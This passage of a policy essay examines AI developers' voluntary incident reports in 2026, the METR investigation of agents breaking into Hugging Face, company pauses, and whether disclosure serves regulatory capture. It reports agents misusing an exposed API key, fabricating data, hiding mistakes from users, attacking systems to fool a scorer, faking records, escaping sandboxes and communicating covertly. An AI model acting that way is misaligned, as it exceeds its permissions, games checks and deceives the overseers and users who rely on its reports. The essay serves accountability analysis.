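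OpenAI released six reports with the framework. One describes a model that tried to look up earnings figures for a California county. It found an exposed API key (a password-like code that lets software use a service) and used it without permission. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made them up and presented them as data from the source. In another case, models being trained wrote notes to themselves with instructions to hide mistakes from the user. OpenAI warned that the six cases don't show how often misalignment happens. But according to The Free Press Journal, the company did say that such notes appeared in about 2% of the summaries GPT-5.6 Sol wrote for itself.

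Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives the dates on which OpenAI discovered several of these cases. OpenAI found the most recent on 9 August, 38 days before publication, the hidden mistakes on 9 July, 69 days before, and learned about the API key on 25 May, 114 days before. The timetable did not yet exist, so none of these delays broke it, but even the shortest was more than twice the 12 business days that OpenAI now allows for a minor investigation.

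It is not publicly known whether OpenAI has kept to the timetable since September. The company has published more unflattering findings, but outsiders can check whether it met the deadlines only if they know when staff classified each case. OpenAI could easily solve this by stating in every report when the event happened, when someone noticed it, and when staff assigned it to a track.

### Who could ask questions, and on what terms

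After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI went further than it had to and let three researchers into its San Francisco offices, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. The two sides agreed on 29 July to a two-day visit, and OpenAI invited the researchers back twice, for six days in all. The researchers received about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another, and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth roughly $400,000 by METR's estimate.

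OpenAI controlled the scope of METR's work. It chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and the agreement limited METR to seven questions. Most were about the agents: what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they worked together, and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh question, whether the test's design had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, and the quality of the company's investigation and planned repairs.

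As a result, METR could explain the agents' behaviour in detail but not the company's. Company staff had seen the models reach the internet in May, but METR had no mandate to ask why they could still do so in July. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told the New York Times that the investigation covered "only a small part" of what had happened. He thought the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure was probably more important, according to *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* in The Indian Express.

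OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. METR says that OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI limited the public report to 30 verbatim extracts from the models' reasoning, although METR's private report contained more than 100.

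A footnote in METR's report is more troubling than the redactions. METR writes that it knew its findings might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected its judgment calls in drafting and editing. It stands by its conclusions, and it deserves credit for admitting the pressure. But any investigator who can enter only by invitation has a reason to consider whether they will be invited again, regardless of who pays for the work.

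The investigation was still useful because it corrected the public account. OpenAI had reported in July that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). METR found that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Many had accidentally received impossible tasks and were looking for a way to pass anyway. Making the answers harder to steal would therefore do little to prevent a repeat, because the agents were willing to attack another company's computers to get a better score.

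OpenAI published its own report on the same day as METR's. The commentator thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's report mostly confirmed what was already known and contained little reflection on the company's decisions or safety culture. He found METR's report far more revealing, though only OpenAI's covered the full two months.

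The researchers also had little time. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers, said that the team learned some of the most important facts, including how the agents had organised themselves, only on its last day in the building. The published account would have missed these facts if OpenAI had not offered the extra visits. The researchers had too much text to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said that these assistants tended to treat what the rogue agents had written as true. This was a serious weakness because about 7% of the transcripts contained records that the rogue agents had faked, though METR found only small faked passages.

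METR had asked for more in a proposal it published in late July, which would let outside experts run the models involved and analyse their training data. OpenAI had deactivated the unreleased model that did most of the work, so METR could not question it, and the agreed scope did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, pointed out that inspectors examine nuclear and aircraft systems even though their makers also have intellectual property to protect. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency, leads aviation accident investigations in the United States, can subpoena evidence and writes the final report itself.

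Anthropic has also given outsiders access before any particular incident. For METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including by escaping from sandboxes and trying to hide what they had done. The report is some of the best evidence available on Google and Meta, which have published little about their own incidents. It also weakens any claim that the events of that summer were unforeseeable, since all four companies had taken part in a study that described the same kinds of misbehaviour two months earlier.

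### Pauses, withheld releases and repairs

Besides publishing reports, several developers stopped work or held back a product, which costs money when rivals keep going. The table draws on posts by OpenAI and Anthropic and on coverage by Axios, Reuters, the Press Trust of India and ETV Bharat.

| Company | Made public | What it paused or withheld | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 18 August | Two weeks of training to prepare its latest models for release; also its largest planned training run, until 28 August | Almost nothing |
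| Anthropic | 31 August | Cybersecurity tests with outside parties; higher-risk training for several weeks | Outside testers would know that their tests had stopped |
| Meta | 15 September | Release of a Muse model, over safety and security concerns | Whether the model comes out |
| OpenAI | By 25 September | All other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | Almost nothing, apart from what customers can still use |
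| OpenAI | 28 September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests | Whether the model comes out |

Outsiders can see that a company hasn't released a model, but not why. The company might cite safety when the real reason is that the model is too expensive to run. A pause in training is even harder to confirm, because a data centre draws power whether it is training a new model or serving customers, and only people inside the company know which it is doing.

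Accounts differ about the cause of OpenAI's September pause. The Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's report, attributed it to an agent that escaped its sandbox on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to the agents that had probed government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, which leaves the company to judge when that condition is met. An outside evaluator working inside the company could verify a pause for outsiders if the contract allowed the evaluator to discuss it. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to such evaluators in September, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

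These pauses are real consequences if they happened as described, and I see no particular reason to doubt it. But the companies chose them, set their length and could have ended them early without breaking any law. A company may choose a surprisingly fair penalty for itself, especially when the public is watching, but that is different from having an outside authority decide the penalty.

Correction is the part the public knows least about. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) says OpenAI's repairs include stronger isolation for research work, wider monitoring of models during training and testing, and clearer rules on when staff should escalate a concern. For GPT-6 Astra, the company also monitors the full record of the model's actions and reasoning, and requires the model to pass an alignment evaluation before wider internal use. In a statement quoted by thezvi,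 OpenAI added that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

It is unclear whether these measures work. An earlier fix failed, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). In early July OpenAI erased an internal message board that its agents had been using to communicate since May, but the group says they found another way to communicate three days later. California alleges that OpenAI spotted the escape of 20 September quickly but was slow to stop it, which suggests that the company's monitoring had improved faster than its response.

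No outside assessment of the repairs appears to be public. METR's agreement excluded the repairs. Signatories of the White House accord have promised to hire auditors, who might examine such repairs but will report to the companies' own boards.

### How well do companies keep their promises?

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues used a detailed scoring scheme to grade 16 companies on what each had publicly shown it was doing to meet the eight commitments that leading companies made to President Biden's White House in 2023. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%, as EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry* also notes. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

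A zero here means that the company had published nothing to earn a mark, not that it left its weights unprotected. A security team may have good reasons not to publish. The study can show that outsiders have no way to check a promise, which is useful to know, but it can't always show whether the company broke the promise or kept it without publishing the evidence.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index of December 2025 has a similar limit, because its 100 indicators cover what developers disclose about their models, from training data to effects on users. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image generator Midjourney scored 14. Part of the fall may come from changes to the indicators and the list of companies rather than from growing secrecy. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* includes a point for naming the program that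 collects text from websites and explaining how site owners can opt out. A company could earn that point and still ignore the owners who opted out.

Google and OpenAI have also skipped documents that the industry usually publishes, and nobody could fine them for it. EA Crux Project records that in 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, which describes a model's testing and limits, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a technical safety report.

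These measurements all predate the summer of 2026, and they are not evidence that a good score for openness predicts safe testing or prompt reporting. In spring 2026, agents from the company that had scored highest for keeping its commitments in August 2025 filled a stranger's wiki with posts, and the company decided not to disclose it.

### Can disclosure work without a statute?

There is a good case that voluntary disclosure can make developers accountable. California and the FTC learned much of what they know about the incidents from disclosures, and OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to find its own intrusions. A business deciding whether to give an agent its passwords can read about the model that used somebody else's API key, and can buy from a competitor instead.

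Voluntary reports can also cover events that the law leaves out. OpenAI has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts fits none of those categories cleanly. California's threshold for reporting is higher still. Reports under the EU code also go to officials, not to the public. No law required OpenAI to publish the case of a model that wrote itself notes about hiding mistakes. Such behaviour may be the most useful warning of all, and a legislature would struggle to define it before anyone had seen it.

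However, much of this case depends on government powers. OpenAI's reports gave California a starting point, and the state could use them because it already had a consumer protection law and courts to enforce it. It also had the legal power to issue subpoenas, and according to the state, OpenAI told its investigators about many more incidents than it had told the public.

The threat of losing customers is a limited check on developers, because most of the people affected in 2026 weren't customers. The incidents mostly involved other people's websites, such as DSEwiki, whose owner had no subscription to cancel. A company that treats its users well may lose very little business even if it is careless with those websites.

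OpenAI's reports cover only the cases that the company found, considered new and decided to publish, and a developer that publishes nothing appears to have fewer problems. Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, believed that the Hugging Face break-in was unprecedented but told the New York Times that he couldn't "know for sure" while reporting remained voluntary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the AI Futures Project, a research non-profit, said that a corner shop must meet safety rules to sell a hot sandwich, while OpenAI can run thousands of agents with "no oversight, no requirements, no licensing". He overlooks the general laws that apply to both, but he is right that no inspector checks OpenAI's sandbox.

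An op-ed in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, takes the argument further. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks. The op-ed argues that such a warning may protect the company from its shareholders but does nothing for the public, who bear the risk and never agreed to it. Its author wanted Congress to block share sales by frontier developers until it had created a licensing system with the power to halt a model. Blocking share sales seems a poor way to intervene, since a developer can do just as much damage with private money. But the point about warnings is sound, because publishing a warning that nobody has the authority to act on mainly changes who can be blamed later.

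OpenAI no longer defends a purely voluntary system. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, wrote in September that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments", and that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing the risks. He wants the law to require prompt written notice to an organisation when a model gets past the organisation's security controls and materially accesses, alters or destroys its protected systems or confidential information. This duty would fill the gap in American law that left Hugging Face and Medicare dependent on OpenAI's goodwill. The duty might not have helped the owner of DSEwiki if the agents only posted on pages that anyone could edit.

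The clearest failing of voluntary disclosure is that nobody can ask a follow-up question and insist on an answer. OpenAI has told the public that its staff saw models reach the internet in May. An investigator with legal powers could require the company to say who was told, what they decided and why the tests went on. A statute with a badly drawn reporting threshold, however, would still let a company stay silent about another incident like the one involving the wiki.

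## Do developers disclose in order to shape the rules?

OpenAI and Anthropic point to the dangers of advanced models when they ask Congress for binding rules, and critics suspect that they publicise those dangers for that purpose. The suspicion is probably wrong for most of the 2026 incidents. Several became public because someone else had found them, and the companies' own reports often made the companies look careless, which a lobbyist would want to avoid. The suspicion is more reasonable for the rules they requested, especially those in a bill that Anthropic circulated privately in the autumn.

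### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is the shaping of regulation to serve the regulated companies. An alarming report about a model creates demand for rules, and the obvious ones are requirements that large developers can already meet, such as safety testing, outside audits and incident reports. A company with billions in revenue can absorb the cost, but a start-up with thirty employees may not be able to. Legislators also need someone to explain what went wrong and how to prevent it. The developer's employees know the most about this, so the company whose model misbehaved becomes the expert adviser and helps to write the law.

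A company's gain from the rules that follow a disclosure doesn't show that it disclosed in order to get them. In 2007 Mattel recalled millions of toys, some of them because of lead paint. The next year Congress required independent laboratories to test children's products. Small toymakers said they couldn't afford the tests, while regulators later allowed Mattel to use its own laboratories. Yet Mattel probably didn't recall its toys to bring about this law.

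The best-known accusation against an AI developer came in October 2025 from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI. After Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark wrote an essay about his fears of the technology, Sacks accused him of concealing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, reported the remark but disagreed with it, judging that Clark and Amodei were sincere and that the two sides really do disagree about what AI will become.

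A month later Anthropic published its report on hackers who had used Claude to automate break-ins. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told an alarmed senator that people who wanted regulatory capture were manipulating him, and that they were using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Some security researchers complained, fairly, that the report lacked technical details, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that would have let others check it. But Anthropic also disclosed that Claude had exaggerated its findings to the hackers and sometimes made them up, which a report meant to frighten people would probably have left out. The report also advised defenders to use AI, which promotes Anthropic's products more than it promotes regulation.

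Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, made a broader version of the charge on 15 September 2026, just after Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that rivals could discuss slowing down together. Ferguson gave his personal opinion that companies seeking both regulations and an antitrust exemption were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a small group of commercially aligned companies shouldn't write the rules. By October the administration was calling the exemption bid "moat-digging", according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

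Ferguson's suspicion about the exemption is well founded. Agreements between competitors to produce less usually harm customers, which is why the law forbids them. It is less clear that he is right about the regulations, because that depends on what the companies requested.

### What OpenAI requested

In March 2025 OpenAI offered to cooperate with the government in return for regulatory relief (Exame, *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA*, 2026). As late as April 2026, critics were calling its policy ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism" (Goldman, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a 'New Deal'*, 2026), which is nearly the opposite of accusing it of regulatory capture.

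On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. Lehane asked for common testing, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, clear incident reporting and shared ways of measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. He wanted the requirements to cover only the "handful" of well-resourced frontier laboratories, not start-ups or small developers.

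That limit answers much of Ferguson's objection, since a rule can't bankrupt a start-up it doesn't cover. The rule could still discourage a company that is about to become large enough to be covered, but a company that size can usually afford an auditor.

The post committed OpenAI to less than its tone suggests. Lehane urged Congress to act before it adjourned and said that several serious proposals were taking shape there, but he endorsed none of them by name. He did endorse four California bills, and admitted that OpenAI had not supported some of them in the past. The legislature had already passed all four, so OpenAI's support could help only with the governor's signature. The main duties in three of them also fall on someone else:

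- SB 813 sets up a process for approving organisations that assess AI risks.
- AB 1405 regulates AI auditors.
- AB 1864 makes companies that synthesise genes screen their orders.
- SB 1119 requires age checks, audits and parental controls for companion chatbots that children use.

Only the last would impose much on a company like OpenAI, which says it had already built some of the protections. The requested duty to notify organisations whose systems its models break into would have burdened OpenAI most, because OpenAI would have had to comply with it that summer.

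Lehane attributed the change of mind to a recent jump in capabilities. OpenAI had also just been through the Hugging Face scandal, and a company that expects regulation anyway has good reason to help write it. OpenAI could have acted out of this self-interest without having wanted the scandal.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

Anthropic had made a more specific proposal in June 2026, calling for mandatory testing for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Amodei wrote that the company intended to back its proposals with substantial funding. In October, a draft bill based on them, the AEGIS draft, leaked to Politico after Anthropic had shared it with a few congressional offices.

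The draft would make large developers test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* sets out how the government could stop a model:

1. An outside evaluator, registered with the department but possibly paid by the developer, finds an imminent risk and reports it within 72 hours.
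2. The risk must be of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. It must come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control.
3. The department asks a federal judge in Washington, D.C. to suspend the model. It can't do so itself, and no other federal agency may halt the model independently.

The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. In June Anthropic had said that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate", as Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reports. Overriding the state rules is consistent with that position only if the federal law is strong.

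Most AI safety advocates who read Anthropic's leaked draft bill criticised it. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, collects their reactions. Nathan Calvin of the AI safety group Encode noted that the department would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the judge would owe its findings no deference and would have to consider the harm to the developer. States would apparently lose the power to suspend a model themselves. Calvin concluded that the country would be less protected than under existing law. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, complained that the draft was weaker than Anthropic's own June framework, which had set strict conditions for overriding state law.

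Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was kinder, calling Anthropic's proposal a "pretty reasonable AI safety bill" and crediting the company with proposing more than its rivals had. He preferred some of its provisions on auditors to those of the FRONTIER Act, but found it weaker on emergency shutdowns and on the government's power to write further rules. He objected most that the government would not license auditors, who would be tempted to compete for customers by offering the least bothersome audit.

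Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, publicly defended the draft, and thezvi printed his defence with a rebuttal. Cimino argued that any preemption should be narrow and that the draft would leave state laws on child protection, whistleblowers and liability in place. He promised to revise the clause, and said some members of Congress wouldn't pass a safety law without limits on regulation. He wrote that the threshold came from California law and that requiring a judge's approval would guard against abuse of a substantial power. The summer's incidents also prompted additions to the draft that would let a court halt a model's use inside the company and require a developer to report a model that broke containment and got into outside systems.

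Cimino is more convincing than thezvi on incident reporting. thezvi complains that the Hugging Face break-in would not have triggered anything under the draft, because it caused neither 50 deaths nor $1 billion in damage. That is true of the power to stop a model, but on Cimino's description OpenAI would have had to report the break-in, which California's law did not require. But the draft is hard to defend on emergencies. If a model is about to do something irreversible, suspending it by mistake costs the developer some revenue, while delaying by mistake could do far more harm. A judge could review the suspension afterwards.

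Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the June framework covered only developers of very large models that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. Such a rule would not keep small rivals out, so it better fits another kind of regulatory capture, in which a company accepts duties it can easily meet and weakens the powers that could hurt it.

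Bullock and the journalist Kelsey Piper both thought Anthropic might fear a hostile executive branch more than a weak one. In 2026 it had reason to, because the government had barred it from Pentagon contracts and forced it to withdraw two models. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic was already wary of government power before that dispute. In July 2024, under President Biden, it asked California's legislature to amend SB 1047, a frontier safety bill that the governor later vetoed, to narrow the state's power to act before any harm had happened. Cimino also says that the AEGIS draft would leave export controls in place, and the government used those to force the withdrawal in June.

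### The statements of 30 November

Seven weeks after the visa disclosure, and shortly after Anthropic had sold shares to the public, Amodei published a second essay on slowing AI development. It contained five principles for legislation, which UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes:

- Developers would assess risks before training a model or using it internally, not just before release, and would publish serious incidents.
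- The government or licensed independent bodies would test models, and a regulator could ban a release.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's.
- A waiting period would slow the use of new models to build their successors.
- Developers could not train or deploy models beyond certain levels of capability without adequate safeguards.

Amodei also wanted states to stay free to set stricter rules, and companies to remain liable for damage even if they had complied with federal law. These are large changes from the AEGIS draft. They address the main complaints about preemption and licensing, and appear to give a regulator more direct power. But they came after Democrats had won Congress, when a weaker bill had less chance of passing, so the change could reflect either persuasion or political calculation.

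The waiting period is the most interesting proposal for judging motive, because it would constrain Anthropic's own work. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that the company merges, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). For 14 days, Anthropic already bars any new model that advances the frontier from helping with research on future models, except safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. If the law copied Anthropic's definition, it would restrain whichever company was ahead and let the others catch up, which a company trying to protect its lead would be unlikely to request. A law that covered every large developer's new models equally could instead help the leader stay ahead.

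Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage that gives a model its basic abilities. He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google, for comparison, had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, replied that rules aimed at laboratories with many lawyers let incumbents write the rules and keep competitors out. He makes a stronger point when he asks who would control the officials with power over AI. Rules that apply only to frontier laboratories would not cover Argil unless the threshold were set too low. Amodei left the threshold to a regulator and gave no figure for computing power or capability, as UA.News notes, so smaller developers have some reason to worry.

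Hours after Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman called for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Under their plan, a company would have to show that it had protected against the risks of a level of capability before moving to it, beginning with whether people can monitor what the model is doing. They did not explain what role the government would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They proposed to track capability with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that laboratories calculate it differently. Because the plan does not say who would enforce the limits, OpenAI gave up little by proposing it, so its statement is weaker evidence of sincerity than Amodei's.

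### Lobbying and state bills

Both companies spent more on federal lobbying in each quarter of 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*, 2026; Quartz, 2026; Infobae, *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington*, 2026).

| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| January–March | $1.6 million | $1 million |
| April–June | $1.97 million | $1.2 million |
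| July–September | $2.11 million | $1.53 million |

These sums are modest for the industry. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) reports that Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute thinks the industry's lobbying has aimed as much at deterring regulation as at winning government support. The filings can't confirm this because they list the bills a company discussed but not which side it took.

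Lehane said in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google needed no antitrust waiver to talk about safety, yet OpenAI's filing for that quarter lists antitrust protection for sharing information among competitors. The statement and the filing could be consistent if OpenAI wanted legal certainty or had something broader than talks in mind, but the filing makes Ferguson's suspicion easier to understand.

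Developers' positions on state bills are more informative than their spending. In 2025 Anthropic angered White House staff by lobbying Congress against the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws (Albergotti 2025, *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*). Amodei called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" and asked for a federal transparency standard instead (Quartz, *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push to stop states*). That September Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 before the legislature passed it. A month earlier, OpenAI had asked the governor to let developers satisfy California's requirements by following federal or European commitments.

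OpenAI's *Public policy agenda* now lists SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws among the state efforts the company supports. The Illinois law requires outside audits, and Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* reports that Calvin, a frequent critic, was pleasantly surprised that OpenAI endorsed it. Lehane calls the approach "reverse federalism," in which similar state laws become a national baseline that Congress can later adopt. Brockman has backed a super PAC that wants a single national framework. A company that helps choose the state model and then asks Congress to copy it has some influence over both state and federal rules.

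### Do the predictions fit?

If developers disclose to shape the rules, their reports should look different from those of developers that mainly want to warn others.

| | If the aim is to shape the rules | If the aim is to warn |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | When legislators are deciding | Soon after discovery |
| What the company reveals | Frightening abilities, and little about its own mistakes | Dull and embarrassing findings as well |
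| Cost to the company | Smaller than the expected gain from the rules | Sometimes larger than any likely gain |
| Rules requested | Duties it already meets, with weak enforcement | Duties that would force it to change |

A company may also publish because somebody else has found out or soon will. This explains OpenAI's acknowledgement of the wiki and RubyGems cases better than either column does.

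The timing of disclosures mostly follows when developers discovered the incidents. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in a day after telling the victim. Anthropic published its three intrusions six days after detecting them. It disclosed the visa applications while Congress was away until after the elections, which would have been a poor time to influence a vote. The exception is OpenAI's six misalignment reports. OpenAI had held some of them for months, then published all six together a week after calling for national rules. But the wiki scandal had broken less than two weeks before the reports came out, and OpenAI may have needed to show that it was being open.

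The content of the reports is harder to reconcile with a lobbying plan. A company that wanted to alarm Congress about AI in general would not volunteer that its staff had seen models reach the open internet weeks before an attack. If California is right that OpenAI told investigators about many more losses of control than it published, the company withheld material from the public that it could have used to cause alarm.

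An incident makes a stronger case for regulating every developer when it is described as a machine escaping human control than when it is blamed on one developer's carelessness in running a poorly isolated test. OpenAI's phrase "warning shot" could help a campaign for rules, but Anthropic at first blamed its own intrusions on an operational failure.

Disclosure has supplied evidence for a federal investigation and, in OpenAI's case, a state lawsuit. This counts against the idea that disclosure is free publicity, but not decisively. A company might accept years of litigation in exchange for rules worth billions, or might have underestimated the litigation. Ferguson has also suggested that the FTC's power to act against companies that fail to disclose data breaches could extend to AI developers, according to The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*.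 If staying silent is also legally risky, disclosure is weaker evidence of a developer's motive.

Anthropic's delay is ambiguous for a similar reason. Its shares rose on the day of the announcement, though a broker's favourable first rating and an index listing came that day too. UA.News reports Albergotti's argument that a slower race would help the laboratories financially, because each new model costs far more than the last and investors would see an easier path to profit. Smaller-scale research also continued during the delay.

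The rules that developers requested best support the charge of regulatory capture, though some support it more than others. The AEGIS draft would have given Anthropic light enforcement and fewer state rules. The November principles would expose Anthropic to heavier enforcement and leave state rules in place. OpenAI's national programme mostly requires what the company says it already does, except for the duty to notify victims.

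### Sincere and useful at once

These explanations can be true at the same time. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle observed that Baptists and bootleggers had both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists on moral grounds and the bootleggers because closed shops sent them customers. An AI company can have both kinds of motive. The commentator Liron Shapira, whom Albergotti quotes, accepts that Anthropic's employees are genuinely worried but thinks the company still benefits from presenting safety as a problem it can work on. A disclosure could be honest and lead to a court case against the company, and still give it influence when Congress writes the law.

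For the public, the motive therefore matters less than whether the facts are right and the rule is good. A requirement to tell hospitals about break-ins doesn't become worse because OpenAI proposed it. Motive matters mainly where outsiders have to trust the company, for example on how often something happens or where to set a threshold.

The economist Alex Tabarrok offers a more general defence, summarised by UA.News. He argues that capture usually takes years and happens out of public view, while AI regulation is being fought over in public and most people distrust the industry. That is a good reason to doubt that companies will get everything they want, but it holds only as long as drafts like the AEGIS one become public. That draft was not public until somebody leaked it, and public criticism then led Anthropic to promise changes.

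### What would settle it

Much of the evidence people cite fits every explanation of why developers disclose. Employees' sincerity doesn't show why executives approved a report, and record lobbying spending would be expected from either a cynical company or a frightened one. A company's call for regulation is also uninformative unless we know what rules it wants.

Internal documents would help more. Philip Morris supported federal regulation of tobacco for years before Congress passed it in 2009, and rivals nicknamed the law the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". In 2005, Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone studied the company's internal papers and found that it had sought regulation partly to repair its image and improve its position in lawsuits. For AI developers, the equivalent would be messages about when to publish an incident, especially any in which policy staff asked engineers to hold a report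 until a hearing or make it sound worse. Messages showing that safety staff had forced publication over lobbyists' objections would be evidence against a lobbying motive. No such messages from OpenAI or Anthropic appear to be public.

Outsiders can also watch what the companies do when a rule would hurt them more than their rivals. If Anthropic lobbied for the waiting period after its lawyers had concluded that the company would lose its lead as a result, or if OpenAI backed a reporting duty that covered all of the alleged 80 incidents, it would be hard to argue that they were shaping the rules for profit. That explanation would be much more plausible if either company praised strict rules in an essay while its lobbyists asked for the AEGIS version. Congress will have to consider new bills in January, and the drafts that the companies send to its members will reveal more than their essays,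 if someone publishes them.

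## How can reports be encouraged without excusing the conduct they reveal?

The usual answer is to treat a company that reports an incident more leniently than one that hides it, without fully excusing either. American regulators have tried versions of this with pilots, polluters, victims of hacking and makers of automated cars. Their experience suggests that leniency encourages reporting mainly when hiding an incident is risky, and that confidentiality suits near-misses better than incidents that harmed someone.

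### What silence costs

A company that weighs only expected cost will report an incident if reporting costs less than staying silent, where the expected cost of silence is the chance of discovery multiplied by the cost of discovery. Suppose Tern, the invented developer whose model booked 300 false hospital appointments, sees a 20% chance that someone will trace the bookings to the company. If that happened, officials would fine it $10 million, so silence costs $2 million on average. If the fine for coming forward is only $1.5 million, Tern will report the incident.

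Private lawsuits can reverse that choice. Suppose the hospital and its patients would win $4 million if they learned whose model it was. Reporting now costs $5.5 million, because they would learn this from the report. Silence costs 20% of $14 million, or $2.8 million. Officials still offer the same discount, but it applies only to their own fine. Real developers face such suits too. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* mentions one that a non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, brought against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

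A penalty for concealment makes silence more expensive. If officials add a $15 million penalty for knowingly hiding an incident, silence costs Tern 20% of $29 million, or $5.8 million, so Tern reports again.

| Rules Tern faces | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official fines only | $1.5 million | 20% of $10 million = $2 million | Report |
| Fines and private lawsuits | $5.5 million | 20% of $14 million = $2.8 million | Silence |
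| Fines, lawsuits and a concealment penalty | $5.5 million | 20% of $29 million = $5.8 million | Report |
| The same, with a 5% chance of discovery | $5.5 million | 5% of $29 million = $1.45 million | Silence |

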